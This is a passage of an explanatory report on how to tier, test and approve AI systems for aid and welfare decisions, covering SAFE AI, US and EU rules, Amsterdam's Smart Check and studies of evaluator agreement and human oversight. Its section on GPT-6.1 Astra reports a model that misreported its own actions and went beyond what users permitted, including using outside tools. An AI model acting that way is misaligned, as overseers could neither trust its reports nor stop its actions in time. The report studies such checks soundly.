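The fieldwork is useful evidence about what people want and why they distrust consultations. It is much weaker evidence that participation catches errors, because it was a structured pilot in which residents had no deployed system to check. A stronger study would give residents a real ranking, record the mistakes they found and compare them with those an ordinary technical test had caught. Until then, it is plausible enough that participation catches errors to act on the idea, particularly for languages that nobody on the technical team speaks.

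The pilot also casts doubt on the framework's timetable. McElhinney and colleagues say it was possible only because FilmAid had spent years building trust in the camp. Yet they give one to two weeks as the typical time for a Tier 2 system, including some co-design. An agency that already works with a trusted partner might manage that, but one that has just arrived could probably hold only a few meetings, and the people with the most to lose might not speak at them. Agencies that expect to use AI in a future emergency should build these relationships now.

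### How a large charity decides

The International Rescue Committee, which now uses AI in 20 projects, bases its approach to risk on performance. After mixed results in early pilots, it decided that a system should answer people directly only once it had proved reliable. SAFE AI instead bases its tiers on the use and its consequences, so an information chatbot that moved from helping staff to answering families would normally go up to Tier 3, however accurate it was.

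The charity's rule is easier to apply to a chatbot, because staff can mark a thousand answers as right or wrong and see whether the system has improved. SAFE AI's descriptions of its three tiers don't include such a pass mark, so a team could correctly place a chatbot in Tier 3 and still not know how many wrong answers are too many.

The rule is less useful for the household-ranking tool, which doesn't interact with families. Staff also can't mark a ranking as easily as an answer, because they would first have to agree whether a household with a sick father needs help more than one with four small children. The tiers at least bring such a tool to an evaluator's attention. An agency would do best to use the tier to determine who takes part in the decision and measured performance to judge whether the system is good enough.

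Local responders have developed a similar approach themselves. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) studies Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are community-run aid groups. It identifies two safeguards that fit risk tiers: checking AI output more thoroughly as the stakes rise, and keeping sensitive records out of AI-assisted drafting. It also identifies a risk that AI-generated solutions may displace what a community already knows about its own situation. An outside agency could use co-design to guard against that risk, but these groups are already part of the community, and for them the danger is trusting the software over one another.

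### Who uses SAFE AI, and who checks?

Version 1.2 replaced version 1.1 in August 2026, and McElhinney and colleagues summarise its three tiers in much the same way. The SAFE AI website invites organisations to adopt the framework but lists none that have. There seem to be no public accounts of a completed pilot, or of an agency that refused a system because of the six conditions. Seven months is a short time for a Tier 3 project, so the lack of public accounts doesn't show that the framework has failed, but there is no known case yet of it protecting a family.

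Published criticism of the framework is also hard to find. The framework's most obvious gap, which McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge, is that agencies assess themselves, approve their own systems and decide whether to keep using them. The framework requires that the team building a system not also approve it, but that team and the approvers may answer to the same director.

The independent audits that McElhinney and colleagues want are still only planned. They would be free for organisations in the Global South, but they depend on money that donors have not yet committed.

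Donors could speed up adoption of the framework by requiring it. The UK foreign ministry has asked other donors to align their expectations with it, and McElhinney and colleagues suggest that donors ask for a risk tier and an account of community involvement with every funding proposal that includes AI. This would reach large agencies quickly. Pooled funds, which combine several donors' money and often pass it on to local groups, currently have no conditions on AI.

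A donor's requirement would also give agencies a reason to choose a low tier, since a Tier 1 proposal needs far less evidence. Donors should therefore read the description of the use before looking at the tier. If a proposal labelled the household-ranking tool Tier 1, "internal decision support", the donor would have reason enough to send it back because of the 30,000 households left without aid.

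## What shows that a system is ready to deploy?

Once a system has a risk tier, an evaluator still has to judge whether it is ready to deploy. This requires evidence about the system, the organisation that will run it and the setting in which its results will affect people.

Tests show how often the system is wrong, for whom, and whether it does better than the method it would replace. An organisation is ready when it has trained staff, a named person responsible for the system and a way to switch it off. The setting is ready when people know about the system and can get mistakes corrected, and when the agency has a plan for serious incidents.

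Good results in one of these areas don't make up for a failure in another. The household-ranking tool could rank families almost perfectly and still be unready if the only person allowed to stop it is on leave during the distribution. It would also be unready if its ranking were little better than random selection, even with a well-staffed appeals line.

### What three sets of rules require

In M-25-21, OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeals, and take feedback from users and the public.

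Much of the evidence goes into the impact assessment. The agency compares the system's expected benefit with that of its existing process, describes the data and considers the effects of using and not using AI. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official has to sign. The signature makes it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else after a failure. But the memo doesn't let the reviewer block a launch, so the official can sign despite serious criticism.

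SAFE AI, the humanitarian framework, divides the decision into four stages, each with its own gate. At the first gate, the agency confirms that the problem is real and that AI suits it. It examines the design at the second gate and the test results at the third. The fourth gate is a review that continues for as long as the system is in use. Under the rules that McElhinney and colleagues set out, a bad result at the third gate can stop a launch even if the agency approved the earlier stages. Before signing off, the agency also records a performance baseline, the results it considers acceptable, so that it can tell later whether the system has got worse.

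The EU's AI Act divides the work between provider and deployer. The provider checks that the system meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). For a benefits system, the provider does this check itself and then signs a declaration. An outside body takes part mainly when the system is a regulated product or one of some types of biometric system.

A public authority or a private organisation that provides public services must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if harm occurs. The body sends the results to the regulator but doesn't need approval. These duties belong to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027.

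| | M-25-21 | SAFE AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Tests that reflect expected real-world results | Tests close to real conditions, with affected people taking part in Tiers 2 and 3 | Provider tests against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Organisation | Regular training for operators, and a fail-safe where practicable | A named person who can pause, change or retire the system | Trained overseers with the authority to do the job |
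| Setting | Timely human review and appeals, where appropriate | Notice before launch, a complaints channel from the first day, an incident plan | Notice to people whom the system helps to make decisions about, and a right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Approval | An official signs to accept the risk | Technical and programme leads approve, and the named person signs the public record | Provider declares that the system complies |

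The US memo is weakest on notice, since none of its seven practices requires an agency to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. The EU's rules are better on this point, but they don't require a deployer to repeat the provider's tests on its own clients. SAFE AI covers the setting most fully, but it leaves the choice of test methods to the agency.

### What would the household-ranking tool's mistakes cost?

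Suppose a test shows that the tool finds 80 percent of the 10,000 neediest households. It misses the other 2,000, and their places go to 2,000 households that need help less.

A supplier could truthfully call the model 90 percent accurate, because it correctly selects 8,000 households and correctly leaves out 28,000, which makes it right about 36,000 of the 40,000. But drawing lots would be 62.5 percent accurate by the same measure and would find only a quarter of the neediest households. The agency should therefore ask what share of the neediest households the model finds.

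The average can also hide a much worse result for one group. Suppose 4,000 of the registered households speak a minority language, and 1,000 of these are among the neediest. The table compares the model with the checklist the agency's caseworkers use now.

| Neediest households | Number | Found by the model | Found by the current method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
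| All others | 9,000 | 7,500 (83%) | 6,300 (70%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 (80%) | 7,000 (70%) |

The model's 2,000 missed households are not in themselves a reason to reject it, because the checklist misses 3,000, as the last column shows. But the model's gains all go to the majority, and it misses 200 more minority-language households than the checklist does. The agency could have caseworkers fill 1,000 places for the minority-language group and let the model fill the rest. This combination might find up to 8,200 of the neediest households.

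To get these figures, caseworkers would have to visit a random sample of households and judge their need without seeing the model's ranking. A sample of 400 would include about 100 of the neediest households, of which only about ten would speak the minority language. If the model found five of those ten, the true share it finds in that group could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points would require about 96 such households, and caseworkers would have to visit roughly 384 minority-language households to find them.

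The agency should count missed households among the worst off separately, because the total number missed doesn't measure how badly off those households are. A family that only just belongs among the neediest 10,000 loses less by being missed than one with no food or shelter. Two models could each miss 2,000 households, but one might miss 50 of the 1,000 worst off and the other 400.

Staff on the phone line would have to handle many calls from households that the model had ranked correctly. Suppose half of the 2,000 missed households call, along with a fifth of the 28,000 that the model rightly left out. That makes 1,000 + 5,600 = 6,600 calls, and only about 15 percent of the callers should win their appeals. At 20 minutes per call, five people would need 11 weeks to handle them all. The agency would need 14 people to finish in four weeks.

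Holding back places for households that win appeals would matter a great deal to those families, but it would do little to make up for a weak ranking. If half of the missed households appealed and won, they would need about 1,670 places. The number of needy households helped would then rise only from 8,000 to about 8,330, assuming that the shorter first list is no more accurate.

A right of appeal may not do much for trust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly.

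### How to test a system without seeing inside it

Agencies often buy AI as a continuing service, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found in the US government. They may never see the code, the model or the training data, but they still have to test the service. OMB suggests either sending queries to the service and studying its outputs, or giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back.

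To use the first method on the household-ranking tool, staff could write several hundred fictional household records and have caseworkers agree on how needy each family is. They would then run the records through the tool and compare its scores with the caseworkers' answers. They could also change one detail at a time, such as the family's language or district, and see whether the score changed. If a family dropped 3,000 places when only its language changed, the agency would have strong evidence of a problem without knowing anything about the code. Because the records are fictional, no real family's details would go to the supplier.

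A small test may miss rare errors. If 300 records produce no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, or 400 households on the full register. Fictional records may also be tidier than real ones, which have missing birth dates and inconsistently spelt names.

The second method requires more trust because the supplier runs the test. The agency should send the records without the correct answers and mark the results itself. It should also keep some records back for a later test, in case the supplier adjusts the model to suit the first set. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a supplier's benchmarks for local languages may not reveal poor performance, so the agency cannot rely on them.

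The contract determines whether the agency can repeat any of this after launch. McElhinney and colleagues want agencies to have a right to audit the system during and after the contract, notice of model changes, and a way to leave with their data in a usable format. For high-risk systems, they add a right to delay updates until the agency has assessed them. They advise treating a supplier's refusal of the basic terms as a reason not to buy. A small charity has little power to insist on such terms, but several charities might have more if they negotiated together.

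The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, for example about contract terms on data rights or testing. All four agreed to start doing so.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model unusually thoroughly and then decided not to use it. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained versions of the model and its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

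The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

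To test for bias, the city first had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications that it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
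| Share of flagged people that it had flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants, but on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse. No adjustment could have fixed every measure, because narrowing the gap on one widens it on another if the true share of problem applications differs between groups. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was reasonable, since the system's mistakes put innocent people under investigation.

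By that measure, the first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It then reweighted the training data so that problem applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those from people with Western nationalities counted for more, and most of the model's gap between the two groups disappeared.

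The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients, did not. In March 2022 the council argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city had removed some variables in response to the council's concerns, but it went ahead with the pilot.

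In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

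The training data was probably part of the problem. More than half of its past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The cut-off of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and a gap of 18 people can easily arise by chance in groups that size. The two accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which would have ruled out a direct comparison between them.

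The city was still right to stop, because it needed evidence that the model was fair and useful, and the pilot hadn't shown either. The project manager, Paul de Koning, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

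Applicants then went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Rejecting a model protects people from its mistakes, but someone still has to fix the process the model was meant to replace.

### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided not to release a system because of its own test results, though this one was more capable than its predecessors. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

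*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal the model had got worse in two areas. The first was deception, because the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. The second was "scope authorization", the company's term for staying within what the user has permitted. The model would carry on with a task without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

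Acting without permission and misreporting are worse together. If an AI agent sends payments without permission but reports this accurately, staff can stop it and perhaps recover the money. If it also misreports its actions, they may not find out until families complain. The model's greater skill would make this more serious, because the model could get further through a task before anyone stepped in.

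An aid agency can test an agent for both faults before using it. McElhinney and colleagues require agents to have clear limits on what they may do alone, a full log of their actions, a tested way to interrupt them and a person accountable for each automated step. Given the GPT-6.1 Astra case, it would be sensible to have separate software keep the log, so that staff don't depend on the agent's own account.

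OpenAI judged its own product and gave up a release it had planned to make within weeks. This is fairly good evidence that an internal check can stop a launch, but it can't show how many other doubtful results the company has let through.

### What should reopen the decision?

An approval covers the system the evaluator examined, in the place and for the purpose they considered. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. This is a good test because it applies even when only the conditions of use have changed.

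The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned for and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. McElhinney and colleagues give a longer list of triggers, which would apply to the household-ranking tool as follows.

| Trigger | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
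| New model version | The supplier updates the model overnight | Rerun the original test records and compare the scores |
| New data | A second agency adds its registrations | Check for duplicates and for differences in how staff recorded need |
| Wider use | A manager uses the ranking to allocate school places | Treat it as a new use case and start again |
| More dangerous setting | Fighting moves close to the camp | Reconsider what a leak of the register would do |
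| Complaints | Twenty appeals come from one valley | Visit families there, including some who didn't appeal |

Even when nothing triggers a review, the framework calls for a formal one at least every three months for busy or community-facing systems in the top two tiers, and every six months for less busy internal ones. Staff should review the outputs of generative systems and the action logs of agents every month. These intervals suit a chatbot better than a one-off cash distribution. If the agency pays all 10,000 households within six weeks, it will have spent the money before the first formal review. It could instead pay 2,500 households at a time and visit a sample of them between rounds.

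After a review, the agency can leave the system alone, change how staff use it, send the problem to the supplier, pause the system or retire it. It can realistically pause the system only if staff have another way to choose households, so it should keep its old checklist and people who know how to use it.

A long period without reported incidents does not prove that a system is safe. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies with no incidents on record to ask whether their reporting works. If nobody calls the phone line for the household-ranking tool, the reason might be that the ranking is excellent or that nobody has the number.

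### Do decision gates become paperwork?

Smart Check is a strong example for critics of decision gates. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, said that officials had used every responsible-AI tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". The bias tests examined whether the model treated groups evenly, which could not settle whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. The Participation Council had taken a position on that question but had no power to enforce it, and city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

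Paperwork can also make a weak project look safer. A manager with an impact assessment, a bias test and a consultant's approval can more easily dismiss a benefit recipient's objection, even if none of those documents addresses it.

Amsterdam's gates produced documents, but they also stopped two versions of the model, the first after a bias test and the second after the pilot. Without these gates, the city might well have put the first version into use and learned about its bias from journalists, as Rotterdam did with its own welfare model.

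The final decision also fell to someone who hadn't built the system. People who have worked on a model for years tend to see a poor result as a problem to solve, so de Koning's request for another year was understandable. Groot Wassink had less invested in the model and would have had to defend it in public. This difference is the main argument for having someone other than the builders approve a system.

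Separating the people who approve a system from those who build it has drawbacks. An approver usually understands the system less well than its builders and relies on documents they wrote. Builders may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. An approver can partly address these problems by commissioning at least one test that the builders neither design nor run.

Both sides should also agree on pass marks before they see any results. For the household-ranking tool, the agency might require that it find at least 70 percent of the neediest households in every language group, because the checklist already does, and that staff resolve every appeal before the last payment. The tool would fail the first requirement whatever its average, because it finds only 50 percent of the neediest minority-language households. It would also fail the second, because five people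 on the phone line could not resolve every appeal in the six weeks before payments finish. The approver should send it back for redesign, with caseworkers choosing the minority-language households and enough staff to answer the phone.

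## How reliable are these judgements?

Two evaluators can follow the same framework carefully and still put the same system in different risk tiers. If this happens often, the safeguards a system gets depend partly on who evaluated it. Agreement between evaluators does not prove that a rating is correct, because they can all make the same mistake.

### Do evaluators agree with each other?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

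κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two evaluators classify the same 100 systems and each calls 20 of them high-risk, but only 10 systems are on both lists. They agree on 80 of the 100 systems. Chance alone would give 68 percent agreement (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 30 systems that at least one evaluator called high-risk, they disagree on 20.

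There seems to be no published figure of this kind for people who independently classify the same systems under the final text of the EU's AI Act. The best-known early study is the German appliedAI Initiative's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023). It classed 18 percent of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and 40 percent as unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used three competing drafts of the law, which lawmakers were still negotiating.

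Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people who build and manage AI systems apply the Act's final text. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of one very large company. Eleven used it while researchers observed, and 67 used it alone. The study shows where participants went wrong, but it can't show whether two people would have given the same system the same class, because each person classified a system from their own work.

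Some participants were unsure whether their software was an AI system. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's rules on machinery. An engineer who knew the machinery rules could therefore get the answer wrong without noticing. The 2026 amendment has since clarified the Act's definition. When the questionnaire asked about banned practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

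These were employees with technical or business backgrounds, working on systems they knew well. A programme officer at a small charity would probably find the questions harder.

Studying the law more closely does not remove the disagreement. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements pointed to a risk specific to AI. These raters were all reading the same text, whereas evaluators who classify a system may also disagree about what it does.

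The role of the human reviewer is especially hard to classify. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) compares how eight classifiers, some human and some language models, labelled the AI used in medical trials. On average, 7.6 of the eight agreed on whether the AI served as a tool, but only 4.1 agreed on whether the arrangement was "human-on-the-loop", in which a person monitors the system and can step in. In six of 15 trials, the people and the models reached opposite conclusions about whether the AI acted first and a human then responded.

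Disagreement about the human reviewer's role is a problem for the US rules, because what the reviewer does can take a use out of the high-impact class. If careful readers can't agree on that role, they are unlikely to agree on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

### Can language models assign the class?

A full compliance assessment under the AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates collected in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). A language model can read a system's description in seconds, so organisations with dozens of systems will be tempted to use a model to sort them.

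The largest trial of this is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which covers 628 German AI start-ups. A language model with web search collected 2,451 use cases from the companies' public materials. Five leading models then classified each use case by majority vote, giving reasons. Two human reviewers checked every label and overruled the models when they disagreed. The institute counted each start-up once, by its riskiest product.

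| Reviewers' final class | Models said high-risk | Models said transparency duties only | Models said low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142 start-ups) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties only (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models matched the reviewers on 501 of these 559 start-ups, or 89.6 percent. They erred towards caution. They rated 197 start-ups high-risk, and the reviewers agreed on 142 of them. The models missed none that the reviewers considered high-risk.

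The perfect result on high-risk start-ups probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' label before they decided. A reviewer who reads "low-risk" followed by a page of plausible reasons has little reason to look for a dangerous use that the description never mentions. The 89.6 percent figure also excludes 69 start-ups that nobody could classify. If those count as failures, the models' success rate falls to about 80 percent.

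When the models and the reviewers couldn't judge a system's risk, the reason was usually missing information. One start-up's software predicted how batteries would age. It could be high-risk if it performed a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the public description didn't say whether it did. Another start-up's software tracked people's movements on video for sports clubs and clinics, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it could also identify them. Software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics, and a supplier could describe it truthfully without mentioning which it uses.

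Wording also affects the result. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tests a language-model system on invented scenarios. The system found 88 percent of the high-risk scenarios, and 82 percent of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble telling limited from minimal risk, where keywords in the description could change its answer.

Models that answer questions about the Act often leave out a condition. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) gives the example of a company asking about its logs. The assistant's answer was to keep them for at least six months, but it omitted the exemption for systems outside the high-risk class. Readers who don't already know the rule would have no reason to think the answer was incomplete.

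Models seem to do better at judging whether a system already classed as high-risk complies with the rules. Marino and colleagues had a language model write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and steered two-thirds of them towards breaking an article of the Act. Three legal experts, from a team of six, scored each extract from 1 (very probably breaks the article) to 5 (very probably complies). Ten models then did the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120, with a kappa of 0.863, weighted to penalise large disagreements more.

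The experts agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for more than two raters. This doesn't mean the model is a better judge than a lawyer, because the two statistics measure different things and Marino and colleagues compared each model with the median of three experts, which smooths out differences between individual experts. On one credit-scoring system, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also gave a 5 would have counted as exactly right, even if the expert who gave a 1 had spotted a real fault.

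Some models were far too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54 percent of the extracts above the experts' median and fewer than 2 percent below it. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but made its scores less accurate in other ways. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a provider can also run the same models on its own documents and rewrite the documents until they pass.

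The results are much worse where there is no legal text to apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results. These poor results are weak evidence about how well models can classify a benefits system, because that task involves matching facts to a list rather than predicting which research ideas will work.

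A ministry can reasonably use a model to find facts missing from a system's description before a person classifies the system. It can also test how stable the model's own classification is. For the household-ranking tool, staff could submit two descriptions, one saying that the tool "selects households for aid" and the other that it "organises registration data to support staff". If the model assigns them different classes, its classification depends on the supplier's wording.

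### Does human review catch a system's mistakes?

The European Commission's position in the draft guidelines was that human oversight should not generally exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. Experiments on people who oversee algorithms mostly support this position. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, argued in its response to the draft that systems with human oversight should generally be exempt.

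The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
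| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Having the scan and the training to read it was not enough to protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions. Experience helped, but even the best group read fewer than half of the scans correctly in those cases.

In criminal justice, algorithmic advice can have almost no effect. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected the cases in which a judge saw a risk score before setting bail. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail. A judge who mostly ignores a score won't copy its mistakes, but won't benefit much from it either.

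Civil servants may be more careful than this suggests, at least after a scandal. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more willing to follow advice from either source when it matched an ethnic stereotype. That pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

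People can catch a model's errors when they have information the model doesn't use. A child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers could also draw on the caller's account and the family's records.

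*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it means that adding a reviewer often made a good system worse. The combination did better than either alone mainly where people were better at the task than the AI. These results are a reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch an AI's mistakes, but they are not a reason to avoid using AI for advice, since people did better with AI than without it.

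The staff member who approves the household-ranking tool's list has none of the call workers' advantages. They have not spoken to the families, and they can't compare 40,000 files. An evaluator can measure how well this check works by planting errors in the list. Suppose the agency adds 50 households that clearly don't qualify to a trial list, and the staff member finds ten. If they were equally good at spotting the model's own mistakes, they would catch 400 of the 2,000 households wrongly selected in the earlier example and miss 1,600. Real mistakes are usually harder to see than planted ones, so they would probably catch fewer than 400. The test also doesn't measure whether they would notice families wrongly left off the list.

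### Do the riskier classes contain more of the harm?

No published study seems to show that recorded AI incidents fall mainly in the classes that frameworks mark as high-risk, or that sorting systems into tiers reduces harm. Xia and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how effective risk assessment frameworks were, and it still is. The EU's classes rest on the considered opinion of lawmakers and the Commission about where harm will occur, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment.

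The AI Act would probably have classed the Dutch benefits model as high-risk, but this hardly counts as a successful prediction because lawmakers wrote the list of high-risk uses after the scandal had brought down a government.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that already held more than 2,200 reports by January 2023, provides raw material for a proper study. The study would need to adjust the incident count in each risk class for the number of systems in use and the likelihood that an incident is reported. Suppose 60 of 100 reported incidents involved high-risk systems, and these made up a quarter of all systems in use. High-risk systems would then have 4.5 times as many reported incidents per system as the rest. If the rules made a high-risk incident twice as likely to be reported, the real ratio would be only 2.25.

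Nobody knows the share of high-risk systems well enough to do this calculation. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, while the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 25 percent of the start-ups in its study as high-risk. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the institute counted a start-up with one high-risk product and four harmless ones as high-risk and ignored the exceptions in Article 6.

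Effective safeguards could also make the risk classes look wrong, because high-risk systems would then cause few incidents and a critic could conclude that they had never been dangerous. To test this, a researcher would have to compare similar systems with and without the safeguards. The EU's delay may allow this, because many systems that enter use shortly before December 2027 will be exempt from the rules for years, while similar ones that enter use shortly afterwards will have to comply. The comparison would be imperfect, since providers with weak systems have the most reason to release them before the deadline.

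The nearest existing work, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), compares 684 US federal documents on AI, including proposals that never became law, with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to AI risks. Public administration and national security got a lot of attention in the documents. Finance and healthcare got less, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. That may not mean that patients are poorly protected, because the study leaves out general laws on hospitals and banks. The ratings are also forecasts rather than records of harm.

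New kinds of AI system could weaken any link between a system's risk class and the harm it causes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents with significant effects on the world could fall outside the AI Act's main duties, because most of those duties apply only to systems labelled high-risk.

Until better evidence exists, a risk tier is best used to decide how closely to examine a system, and a low tier does not show that the system is safe.

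### What would make the ratings more reliable?

Adding a second evaluator is the simplest remedy. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems, 20 of which are truly high-risk, and each evaluator misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the others. One evaluator would miss four high-risk systems. If two worked independently and either could flag a system, they would together miss about one. False alarms would rise from eight to about 15, but that is usually worth accepting to miss fewer high-risk systems.

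These gains depend on the evaluators working independently. A second evaluator who sees the first one's answer, as the reviewers of the German start-ups saw the models' answers, will tend to repeat its mistakes. The second evaluator should write down their own answer before seeing the first one's.

Evaluators should then discuss their judgements. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement rose from 53 percent before the discussion to 68 percent for the revised judgements in which researchers felt strongly confident. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal, which is easy to fix. Part of the rise came from setting aside uncertain judgements. An evaluator can't set aside a difficult system, but they can record that they are unsure and send the system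 to a third person.

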